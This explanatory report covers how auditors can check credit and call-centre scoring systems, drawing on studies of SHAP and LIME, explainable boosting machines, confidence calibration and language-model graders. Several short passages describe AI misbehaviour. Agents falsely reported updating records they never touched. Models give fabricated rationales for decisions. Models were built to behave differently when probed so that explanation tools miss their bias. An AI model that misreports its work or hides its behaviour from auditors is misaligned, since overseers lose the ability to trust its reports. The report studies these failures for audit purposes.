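In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets. For one model, a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk categories from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

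Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. But the data scientists had no good way to decide which list to use. In a follow-up survey, 14 people said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, about a third had no answer, and only two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better.

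Agreement between explanation methods isn't strong evidence that their explanations are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, so a developer can adjust how much they agree. An auditor therefore can't assume that a list of features is right because SHAP and LIME both produce it.

In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a biased model whose SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless. This is possible because both methods run the model on artificial applicants, and the model can behave differently on them than on real ones. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, still lists this as a known weakness of both methods, along with LIME's instability.

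### The FinRegLab study

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with the Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess on a detailed test of explanation tools for credit, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The researchers used American credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10 percent and treated them as refused. Commercial vendors and the researchers then used SHAP or LIME to name four reasons for each refusal. They chose four because American rules discourage lenders from giving more.

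Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They looked for applicants who closely matched a refused applicant on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the matching applicants too. The table shows the average share of matching applicants that the model accepted, so lower is better.

| How the four reasons were chosen | Complex models | Logistic regression |
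|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 27% |

On the complex models, LIME's reasons were only slightly better than randomly chosen ones. SHAP did much better, but its results depended on how people used it. Two of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their attribution regardless of direction, so they can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24 percent of the lookalikes.

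The researchers also improved the four named inputs and ran the models again. Even with the best tool, the complex models accepted only 15 percent of refused applicants. A model with hundreds of inputs gives little weight to each one, so four accurate reasons can still leave out most of what led to the refusal. Blattner and Spiess found that an input's full effect appears only when related inputs change with it.

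Different SHAP tools often gave the same applicant different reasons. On average, two tools shared 2.4 of their four reasons for the logistic regression, but only 1.3 for the complex models. Some reasons differed only in detail, since one tool might name a 30-day delinquency and another a 60-day delinquency on the same mortgage. When the researchers grouped inputs by topic, the overlap rose by almost one reason.

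The study found that SHAP's reasons were clearly better than chance, but it could not show that they were the right reasons, and its models were simpler than those that lenders use in production. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data, as Patel did on census data. But a stable method can give the same misleading reasons every time. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations* that guidance for insurance supervisors accepts Shapley values and LIME as long as users recognise their limits.

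### When the explainer has something to hide

In the FinRegLab tests, the people operating the tools were trying to give good explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that attributions fail when the person explaining and the person checking have opposed interests. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work, but a bank and a customer who suspects discrimination want different things, and the bank produces the explanation.

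The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and, to some extent, the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94 percent of predictions, and SHAP could explain them differently even where they agreed. The researchers argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so an outsider cannot prove a plausible explanation wrong. Explanations can also look sensible when the model is worthless. On a breast cancer dataset, the researchers found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy from those of a model trained on random labels.

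They add that checking the explanations is pointless. To check whether an explanation matches the model, examiners have to run the model on cases they choose themselves. With that access, they can test the model for discrimination directly and don't need the bank's explanation.

A regulator could take most of these choices away from the bank by fixing the method, settings, reference population and random seed before the bank receives any applications, and by having someone independent recompute the attributions. This is technically feasible. Patel fixed the seeds so that every explanation was reproducible, and used a hash, or digital fingerprint, to confirm that the model had not changed. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary produce the explanation reports instead of the scoring companies.

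Fixed rules would make the explanations of different applicants comparable, and would stop a bank from choosing a convenient comparison for each applicant or rerunning the method until it gave a convenient answer. But the bank would still choose the model and prepare its inputs, and the work on age bands shows how much the preparation can matter. The bank would also know in advance how the regulator would calculate the attributions, so it could choose the model with the most flattering explanations from several that were equally accurate. If someone had built the model to mislead SHAP, an independent auditor who recomputed the attributions would get the same misleading numbers. Recomputation can show that the bank followed the agreed procedure, but not that the attributions give a true picture of how the model treats people.

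Bordt and colleagues are right that an examiner looking for discrimination should test the model's decisions directly. They are less convincing when they call explanations useless to anyone who can run the model. A refused customer wants to know the reasons for one decision, which statistics about thousands of other customers don't provide. A fixed procedure is useful for this, especially if the examiner also changes each stated reason and runs the model again. In the missed payment example, this second step would show the drop of 0.6, which can't be seen from the attribution of 0.4.

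### Models with exact contributions

Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models that people can read directly, but they knew of no research that had tested such models between parties with opposing interests. One directly readable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft researchers developed and the city of Amsterdam chose for screening welfare applications.

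An EBM learns a separate curve for each input. Like XGBoost, it builds many small trees, but each tree uses only one input, so the trees for that input add up to a single curve. To score an applicant, the EBM takes one value from each curve and adds them to a constant. This is close to a scorecard with very narrow bands, and for yes-or-no predictions the EBM also adds the values as log odds. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its explanations as exact, because the contributions they show are the same values the model adds to produce the score.

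An EBM can also learn a joint effect for selected pairs of inputs and list it separately. If we ignore the log odds for simplicity, it could store the earlier example as four entries that add up to 0.8: a constant of 0.1, 0.2 for the missed payment, 0.1 for the full card, and 0.4 for having both. Removing the missed payment removes both the 0.2 and the joint 0.4, so an auditor can find the correct drop of 0.6 by adding those two entries.

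Exact contributions don't solve all of the earlier problems. If two inputs are closely correlated, training can split their effect between them almost arbitrarily, and the EBM will use that split. A developer can still choose the age bands before training. But the auditor no longer has to check that the list matches the model and only has to judge whether the model is reasonable.

### What exact contributions cost

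The evidence for the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate depends on which models the EBM is compared with. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, and *TabAbax* (2026) contains results from November 2026 for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The table shows the best version of each model.

| Model | Elo rating | Average error gap |
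|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

The Elo rating works as it does in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means a model should win 91 percent of comparisons. The error gap is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's on each dataset, averaged over all datasets.

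XGBoost's lead of about 105 points means it should beat the EBM on roughly 65 percent of datasets. But the gaps imply that the EBM's errors are only about 3 or 4 percent larger than XGBoost's. The EBM entry combines several tuned versions, which makes its contributions harder to read. A single tuned version scored 1,220.

The EBM is much further behind Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model. Developers train such models on large numbers of tables in advance, so the models can make predictions for a new table without being trained on it from scratch. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98 percent of datasets, and the EBM's errors are roughly a fifth larger. When *TabArena* first appeared in 2025, the leading method was only 277 rating points ahead of the EBM. Ratings from different years are not strictly comparable, but the accuracy gap between the EBM and the best available model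 is larger now than it was then.

On some data, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) predicts almost as well as opaque models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that predict heart disease from health surveys. In one main comparison, the EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, a foundation model, 0.8440. The differences were too small to matter by a standard the researchers had set in advance. In credit scoring, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the advantage of tree-based models over logistic regression as "material but not overwhelming", which suggests that an EBM would need only a small improvement over logistic regression to match them.

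Attributions also take longer to compute for foundation models. In the heart disease study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Patel's settings for KernelSHAP, 1,500 groups with 40 background people each, require 60,000 model outputs to explain one person. At TabICL's speed, a single explanation would take about 13 minutes, and recomputing the explanations for 3,000 refused applicants would take an auditor almost a month.

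## What a model's confidence tells an auditor

Many systems provide neither points nor attributions. The second system at the call centre, for example, labels a call "compliant" and reports only a confidence of 0.82. An auditor can still learn a good deal from that number, but first has to find out where it came from, because people use the word "confidence" for at least four different things.

### Four numbers called confidence

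A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of options. It computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "compliant" gets 0.82, "not compliant" gets 0.18. The probability measures how strongly the model favours one option over the others, so it can be high even when the right answer isn't on the list.

Some vendors convert this probability again before reporting it. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the formulas for two recent products, Jev and Laya. Jev reports (kp − 1)/(k − 1), where p is the highest probability and k is the number of options, so a random guess gets 0. Laya reports p itself as "answer confidence" and a second figure, based on how widely the probabilities are spread, as "confidence". If there are two options and the more likely one has a probability of 0.82, Jev reports 0.64,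 while Laya reports an "answer confidence" of 0.82 and a "confidence" of 0.32.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the token probability of the answer. If "not" has a probability of 0.9 and "compliant" then has 0.8, the answer "not compliant" has 0.72. This measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, so some of the remaining 0.28 may belong to "non-compliant", which means the same thing. Vendors often withhold token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

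When an auditor asks a language model how sure it is, the model generates its reply, such as "82 percent", the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, rather than how often they are right when they express it.

The fourth kind of confidence comes from running the same model several times. If eight of ten runs label the call "compliant", the agreement is 0.8. This measures how stable the model's answers are, and stable answers can still be wrong. The small language model that approved all 32 of Han's credit applicants repeated every decision, so its agreement would have been 1.0.

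### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 82 percent of the outputs with a confidence of 0.82 are correct. To test this, an auditor sorts outputs into bands of similar confidence and compares each band's mean confidence with the share of its outputs that are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

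Here n_b is the number of outputs in band b, and n is the number in all bands together.

Suppose one band holds 1,000 outputs with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 820 of them are correct. The accuracy is 0.82, so the gap is 0.13. A confidence of 0.95 implies about 50 errors, but the auditor found 180. If the test covered 4,000 outputs in total, this band adds 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.0325 to the ECE. Chance can't explain the gap, because it would rarely move the accuracy of 1,000 outputs by more than 2.4 percentage points. With only 20 outputs, it could move the accuracy by about 17 points, so it could explain a 13-point gap.

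The gaps can be much larger. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to solve. It then attempted them, and the researchers checked its proofs by computer. The table covers the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open.

| Stated confidence | Problems | Mean confidence | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
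|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by the number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's confidence scores implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine.

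A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still help a reviewer choose which outputs to check first. Here, the model solved 24 percent of the 17 problems with a confidence of at least 0.75, compared with 7 percent of the rest. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. This is an AUROC of about 0.71, where 0.5 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one.

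ECE depends on how the auditor draws the bands, and small bands tend to inflate it. A low ECE can also be misleading. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 percent right, but its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who knows which questions require converting minutes to hours can predict every failure. Vendors often recalibrate a model by adjusting its confidence values, but an adjustment based only on confidence can't separate two groups of answers with the same value. The auditor therefore has to calculate calibration separately for different kinds of case.

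### What an outsider can check

To test calibration, an auditor needs a set of outputs, the confidence attached to each, and an independent judgement of which outputs are correct. The auditor doesn't need the code or the training data, so the test works even if the vendor keeps them secret.

Judging whether outputs are correct is the expensive part of an audit, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do it for fewer outputs. The auditor picks outputs at random within each confidence band, measures their accuracy, and weights the result by the band's share of all outputs. This gives a valid estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence values are badly calibrated. In simulations with 8,000 answers from GPT-5.5, checking 200 answers typically gave an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true accuracy of 80.5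 percent. Taking equal numbers from every band raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in a few large bands. An auditor who checked only low-confidence answers would miss the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026), in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, used confidence only to help prioritize an auditor's work. Their software read balances and due dates from 500 credit card statements with an average confidence of 0.781. Auditors checked 20 of the statements and found nearly every value correct. Vasudevan and Natarajan describe the software's confidence as deliberately conservative. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it is still miscalibration, and a bank that took the figure literally would conduct many unnecessary reviews.

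None of these tests helps the person affected by a single output. If the first system deducts 10 points for a missing identity check, the agent can point to the moment in the recording where the check took place. If the second system labels the call "not compliant" with a confidence of 0.82, the agent can dispute the label, but the system gives no reason that the agent could rebut. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, about 18 of every 100 verdicts with that confidence are wrong, and the confidence score doesn't show which ones.

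Confidence also doesn't show what a decision depends on. Brom and Weigang give two Portuguese requests that a version of Laya classified with a confidence above 0.99. In the first, a question about time zones, a single word accounted for almost all of the probability. In the second, a request for calendar notifications, removing any one word changed nothing.

### Recent measurements of language models

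Language models' stated confidence usually exceeds their accuracy. Choi and colleagues gave eight models 1,000 questions that included images, and all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points.

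ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25 percent scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, so they would have scored better by guessing and admitting it.

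The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, but the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, while the researchers rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, by a margin too small to show in the rounded scores.

In some tests, a model's stated confidence doesn't even help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the score mostly indicated which model had answered. The paper cites research that attributes overconfidence to training methods that optimise a reward.

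Newer versions have replaced several of these models. The results are a good reason to test the system a bank uses, but they can't substitute for that test.

### An audit of Jev and Laya

Brom and Weigang carried out one of the most thorough outside checks of model confidence so far. They audited Jev 1.13 and five versions of Laya, two of which had extra training on 11,274 Portuguese examples. Jev and Laya are "typed decision models", which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in a single step. Companies use such models to route messages or to check whether a contract contains a certain clause. Jev is available only over the internet from its vendor, TypeSafe, which doesn't publish the model's architecture, size or training data. Laya's weights are public.

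The main data were 2,000 short requests to a voice assistant, in matching Portuguese and English versions. For each request, the models chose between the correct intention, such as setting a calendar entry, and four wrong ones. Brom and Weigang used half of the requests to adjust the models and the other half to measure them. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE as returned | ECE after adjustment | AUROC |
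|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 94.7% | 0.020 | – | 0.905 |
| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 73.1% | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.825 |
| The same with extra training | 97.3% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.928 |
| Jev, English | 96.2% | 0.019 | – | 0.894 |
| Laya "typed-decisions", English | 90.1% | 0.232 | 0.022 | 0.884 |

The adjustment, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. It worked well for Laya overall, but it can't correct Jev, because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives about three quarters of its answers exactly 1.00. The averages also hid larger errors on some types of request. The multilingual Laya's adjusted ECE in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times, though part of that difference comes from the small number of such requests.

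TypeSafe states in its documentation that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", and that such rates describe groups of predictions, not single answers. Brom and Weigang tested this. Of the answers Jev gave at 1.00, 724 of 728 were correct in Portuguese (99.45 percent, with a margin of error from 98.60 to 99.85) and 776 of 780 in English. Taken literally, the vendor's statement is false, but the results are consistent with rounding, since 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up. Users had no warning about the eight wrong answers across the two languages.

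Their validation protocol has two parts. The first labels every claim about a system as coming from the vendor's documentation on a given date, the program code, or a measurement others can repeat, or as "not published". The date matters because within three weeks TypeSafe's documentation went from listing only text input to listing experimental image input and a new model version.

The second part turns seven controls into measurements. The user checks the format, length and language of inputs, compares the model with a second, independent one, and records every call with its model version. The user also reruns a fixed set of questions over time and watches for unusual patterns, such as one option suddenly becoming common. The user sends uncertain cases to a person and has someone check a sample of the decisions the system made alone. An outsider can apply all seven controls to a closed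 model like Jev.

### Thresholds and "undecided"

A company that sends uncertain cases to a person has to set a threshold. The system decides alone when its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise returns "undecided", an option that the EU's draft Annex 22 also raises for medicine manufacturing. If the model is calibrated, the cheapest threshold follows from two costs:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong decision)

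If a wrong decision costs as much as ten human reviews, the model should decide alone only when its confidence is above 0.9. At 0.9, a well-calibrated model has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the expected cost of letting it decide is 0.1 × 10 = 1 review, the same as asking a person. This calculation gives the wrong threshold if the model is miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. In Brom and Weigang's test, setting the threshold this way for the multilingual Laya model cost the equivalent of 0.99 reviews per request with its original confidence scores and 0.79 after temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores to improve calibration.

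A regulator might instead want a guarantee, for example that 99 percent of the decisions nobody reviews are correct. The obvious method, choosing the lowest threshold at which a labelled sample reaches 99 percent, doesn't provide one, because the sample's accuracy is only an estimate. Where the target is hard to reach, this method misses it about half of the time. Brom and Weigang ran 190 tests, each with thousands of repeated samples, and counted a method as failing a test if it missed the target in clearly more than 5 percent of those samples. The obvious method failed 147 tests. Learn then Test, which lowers the threshold only while the sample gives strong statistical evidence that the target is met, failed none.

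This extra safety leaves more requests for people to decide. On the Portuguese requests with a target of 99 percent, Jev decided 848 of every 1,000 requests alone under the obvious method, but only 338 under Learn then Test. Even if every checked decision is correct, supporting a claim of 99 percent takes about 300 checked decisions above the threshold, and supporting 95 percent takes about 60. A vendor's 50 perfect examples are therefore too few to support a promise of 99 percent.

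Sometimes no confidence threshold is reliable enough, and every case should be left undecided. When the models rated the truthfulness of political claims on a six-level scale from the text alone, Jev was right on 32 percent of all claims and on only 45 percent of its 20 most confident answers. No method found a threshold that supported even a 90 percent target.

### How calibration expires

Every calibration result describes one model on one kind of data. Brom and Weigang used 1,000 English requests to set a threshold at which 95 percent of the answers accepted from Jev should be correct, then applied it to a different 1,000 requests in 51 other languages and regional versions. Jev met the target in eight of the 51. Its ECE stayed at 0.030 or below throughout, so a regulator looking only at the ECE would have missed the other 43 failures. In English, 96.2 percent of the accepted answers were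 correct, only 1.2 points above the target, and accuracy fell by more than that in most of the other languages.

Ordinary typing errors also caused Jev and the Laya version with extra training to miss the target in most of the conditions tested. Calibration worsened more when the subject changed. Jev's ECE rose from 0.020 on the Portuguese requests to 0.171 on tweets about finance.

Data also drift over time, as customers start asking for new things. In a simulation where new kinds of request appeared partway through, a model with a fixed threshold fell below its 95 percent target in 94 percent of the later batches. Choosing the threshold again for every batch of 500 cut this to 37 percent, but required about 300 human labels per 1,000 requests.

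A new model version needs a new test even if it seems to behave like the old one. Jev 1.13 and 1.14 made the same decision on about 99 percent of requests, but that doesn't show that their confidence values mean the same thing. Newer models also aren't always better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of all 15 models, 0.367, behind older models from the same company. If the call centre's vendor updates its model in March, a calibration report from January doesn't cover the updated model.

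### The case for a tested opaque score

People who defend opaque scores argue, with good reason, that calibration compares a score with what turned out to be true, while many itemised scores have never been tested this way. SCHUFA, for example, publishes its points without default rates. A regulator can see from a calibration table for 10,000 calls how many errors to expect at each level of confidence, but 10,000 itemised lists may show only that the sums are right.

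This is a good argument for testing scores, but not for leaving out the reasons. If a lender says that 600 points mean odds of 50 to 1, anyone with repayment records can check that claim in the same way. Calibration also depends on who decides what counts as correct. At the call centre, a verdict is correct if human reviewers agree with it, so if the reviewers apply an unfair checklist or share a prejudice, a perfectly calibrated model will reproduce the same unfairness.

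The stronger argument is that requiring a model to give reasons can make it less accurate. On tables of data, an EBM with exact contributions had only slightly larger errors than XGBoost. The loss of accuracy can be far greater on text. Brom and Weigang rebuilt Laya's final stage so that each piece of the text added an exact amount to the score for each option. Accuracy fell by 28.7 points in Portuguese and 31.8 in English, from about 97 percent to between 59 and 75 percent, depending on the language and the training run.

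The exact amounts were poor explanations because the earlier stages had already mixed information from the whole text. Each amount therefore belonged to a position in the text rather than to the word at that position. In Portuguese, a median of 69 percent of the evidence fell on technical markers instead of words. A compromise version lost just under 4 points of accuracy, and most of its evidence still fell outside the words.

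For short texts, Brom and Weigang found it better to keep the original model and calculate exact Shapley values. They split each request into at most eight words or phrases and ran the model on every combination, which takes no more than 256 runs. The median was 64 runs, compared with 514 for KernelSHAP's approximation. With Jev, this cost about $0.0006 per decision. But Jev's scores are rounded, so if it returns 1.00 both with and without a word, nobody outside TypeSafe can tell how much the word mattered. As a result, Brom and Weigang could identify the most important word or phrase with certainty in only about a fifth of Jev's decisions.

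## Itemised scores written by language models

Many companies now have a language model write the reasons for a score. The model reads a phone call, a clinical note or the transcript of an AI agent's work, applies a written rubric (a list of criteria), and lists deductions with a reason for each. The first system at the call centre could work this way. It would still give a score of 82, with 10 points off for the missing identity check and 8 for the missing disclosure, but an opaque model would have judged whether the agent broke each rule.

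Companies use language models to score calls because people can't listen to all of them. Human reviewers typically check less than 5 percent of a contact centre's calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). A language model can check every call, answering questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?"

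An itemised score written by a language model looks like SCHUFA's points table, where eight months at an address earns 6 points no matter who looks it up. But the model has to judge whether an agent acknowledged a customer's concern, because that can't be looked up in a table.

Ordinary code can do the arithmetic instead of the model. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a rubric for AI-written investment banking documents and recommends "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". If code subtracts the points, the total will be right, but the model can still pick deductions to match its overall impression of the call.

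### Checking one deduction

An auditor can test each deduction in four ways. Software can do part of each test, but a person has to do the rest.

| Test | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quoted evidence exist? | Search the transcript for the quote | Whether the quote supports the deduction |
| Was the cited rule in force? | Compare the rule with the official version for that date | Whether the rule covers this case |
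| Does a second grader agree? | Run another model and list the disagreements | Who is right when graders disagree |
| Does the finding disappear without the evidence? | Edit the transcript and run the grader again | Whether the edit changed only the evidence |

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that automates much of the first two tests. A language model first turns a human rubric into a checklist, with rules about what counts as evidence for each item. The model might write a different checklist next time, so RULERS saves one version, computes its hash, and uses it for every text. The grader then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which software checks against the text.

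A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the checklist since the grading, but a person still has to compare the checklist with the original rubric to check that they mean the same thing.

Searching for quotes catches invented evidence, but it can't confirm an omission, because there is no sentence to quote. Omissions are common. In *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 graded AI answers to questions about the American manual on road signs and signals. Most of the points that one leading model lost were for omissions, such as missing definitions, exceptions or citations. A simple program that compared the words of each answer with a reference answer detected these omissions poorly. It flagged something missing in 216 answers that had full marks, mostly because they were refusals worded differently from the reference, and found nothing missing in 173 answers that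 had lost marks.

Omissions are easier to check when a computer has logged the actions. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes AI agents that said they had updated a record when the log showed they had never called the necessary tool. Software can confirm such an omission without relying on a model's judgement. At the call centre, a log entry showing that the caller had entered a PIN could settle the dispute over the identity check.

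Further processing can also break the link between the deductions and the score. RULERS converts its checklist results into a final score using a statistical model fitted to 200 texts that people had scored. On one set of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (where 1 is perfect) was 0.71 with RULERS and 0.44 when it gave a score directly. Part of that gain probably comes from the 200 human scores, although further tests by Hong and colleagues suggest they don't explain all of it. But the conversion multiplies some results together and adjusts the scores to match the spread of human scores, so the final score is no longer a sum of listed points, and an agent may not be able to find out a fixed number of points lost for one failed item.

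### Agreement with human experts

The percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading. If each passes 95 percent of calls at random, they will agree on more than 90 percent of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models clarify scientific problems, a model grader and human raters gave the same verdict on one criterion in 83.8 percent of 80 cases. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.20. This implies that they would have agreed on about 80 percent of cases by chance.

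Most of the recent results are much better. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tested six model graders on replies from voice assistants. Papers from 2026 covered undesirable chatbot behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*), financial research reports (*FinResearchBench II*), legal answers (*LexRubric*) and the steps of a model's reasoning (*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*).

| Source | Items or comparisons | Model–human agreement | Model–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
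|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | 1,712 | – | 0.77 to 0.87 | – |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | 664 | 89.3% | 0.76 | – |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | 4,052 | 84.8% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *LexRubric* | – | 79.4% | 0.59 | – |

In the two studies with a human comparison, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can apply a clear rubric, but with 86.7 percent agreement, a human reviewer would still dispute two or three items on a 20-item checklist.

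Graders can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the evidence. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*, the model and the human annotators also named the reasoning step each item concerned. When both named a step, they chose the same one only 80.7 percent of the time.

Agreement also varies between criteria. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared human and model scores for 242 customer service conversations with AI voice agents. The averages were close for how efficiently the voice agent used its turns, but for safety around irreversible actions, the human averages in telecom were four to six times higher than the models'. In one setup, the main human annotator's average was 0.98, which implies about 0.18 for GPT-4.1. The other two annotators averaged 0.87 and 0.88, so one unusual annotator can't explain the gap. The similar averages for efficiency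 don't prove agreement, because graders can have the same average while disagreeing about individual conversations.

A human check is also less informative if the reviewer has already seen the model's verdict. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), one expert rated 180 outputs on forms that already showed the model's scores. Their agreement was 0.60 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, but the paper warns that seeing the scores probably inflated it. The expert was still more lenient than the model, by 0.40 points on outputs the model rated highly and by 1.44 on those it rated worst. Part of the larger gap is a statistical effect, since the model's lowest ratings include those that are too low by mistake. But people would also be most likely to dispute these low ratings. At the call centre, second reviewers should grade the call before they see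 the model's deductions.

### Agreement between models and between runs

Checking a model's scores with a second model is cheaper than using a human reviewer, but the two models can make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on the same items. On a rubric for task quality, agreement between models and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58 and 66 percent as high. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model graders agree more with one another but not with people. A company could therefore rewrite its rubric until its model graders all agree without bringing their scores closer to its own experts' judgement.

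Disagreement between models is useful for deciding which items people should review. In *FinResearchBench II*, a panel of three models split on 616 of the 4,052 items, and the three human analysts also split on 60 percent of those. A call centre could send such items to a person, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones in case all the models were wrong.

A model can give nearly the same verdicts each time it grades the same answers. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about software code five times, and all five verdicts matched on 99.2 percent of 510 rubric items. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately from agreement with human ratings.

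Narrow, self-contained criteria seem to help graders agree, and *SWE Atlas* attributes its three graders' agreement to such criteria. Models agree less on broader questions. Ahuja had four models score banking documents on seven criteria, including how useful each document would be for a decision. The average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.52 for usefulness and at most slightly higher for the other criteria, although all four ranked the same model's documents last.

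### Did the evidence cause the deduction?

A model may deduct points for a reason other than the one it gives, even when the quote it cites is real and an expert agrees with the deduction. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls it rationalisation bias when a model regularly writes persuasive reasons that cite features which did not cause its decision.

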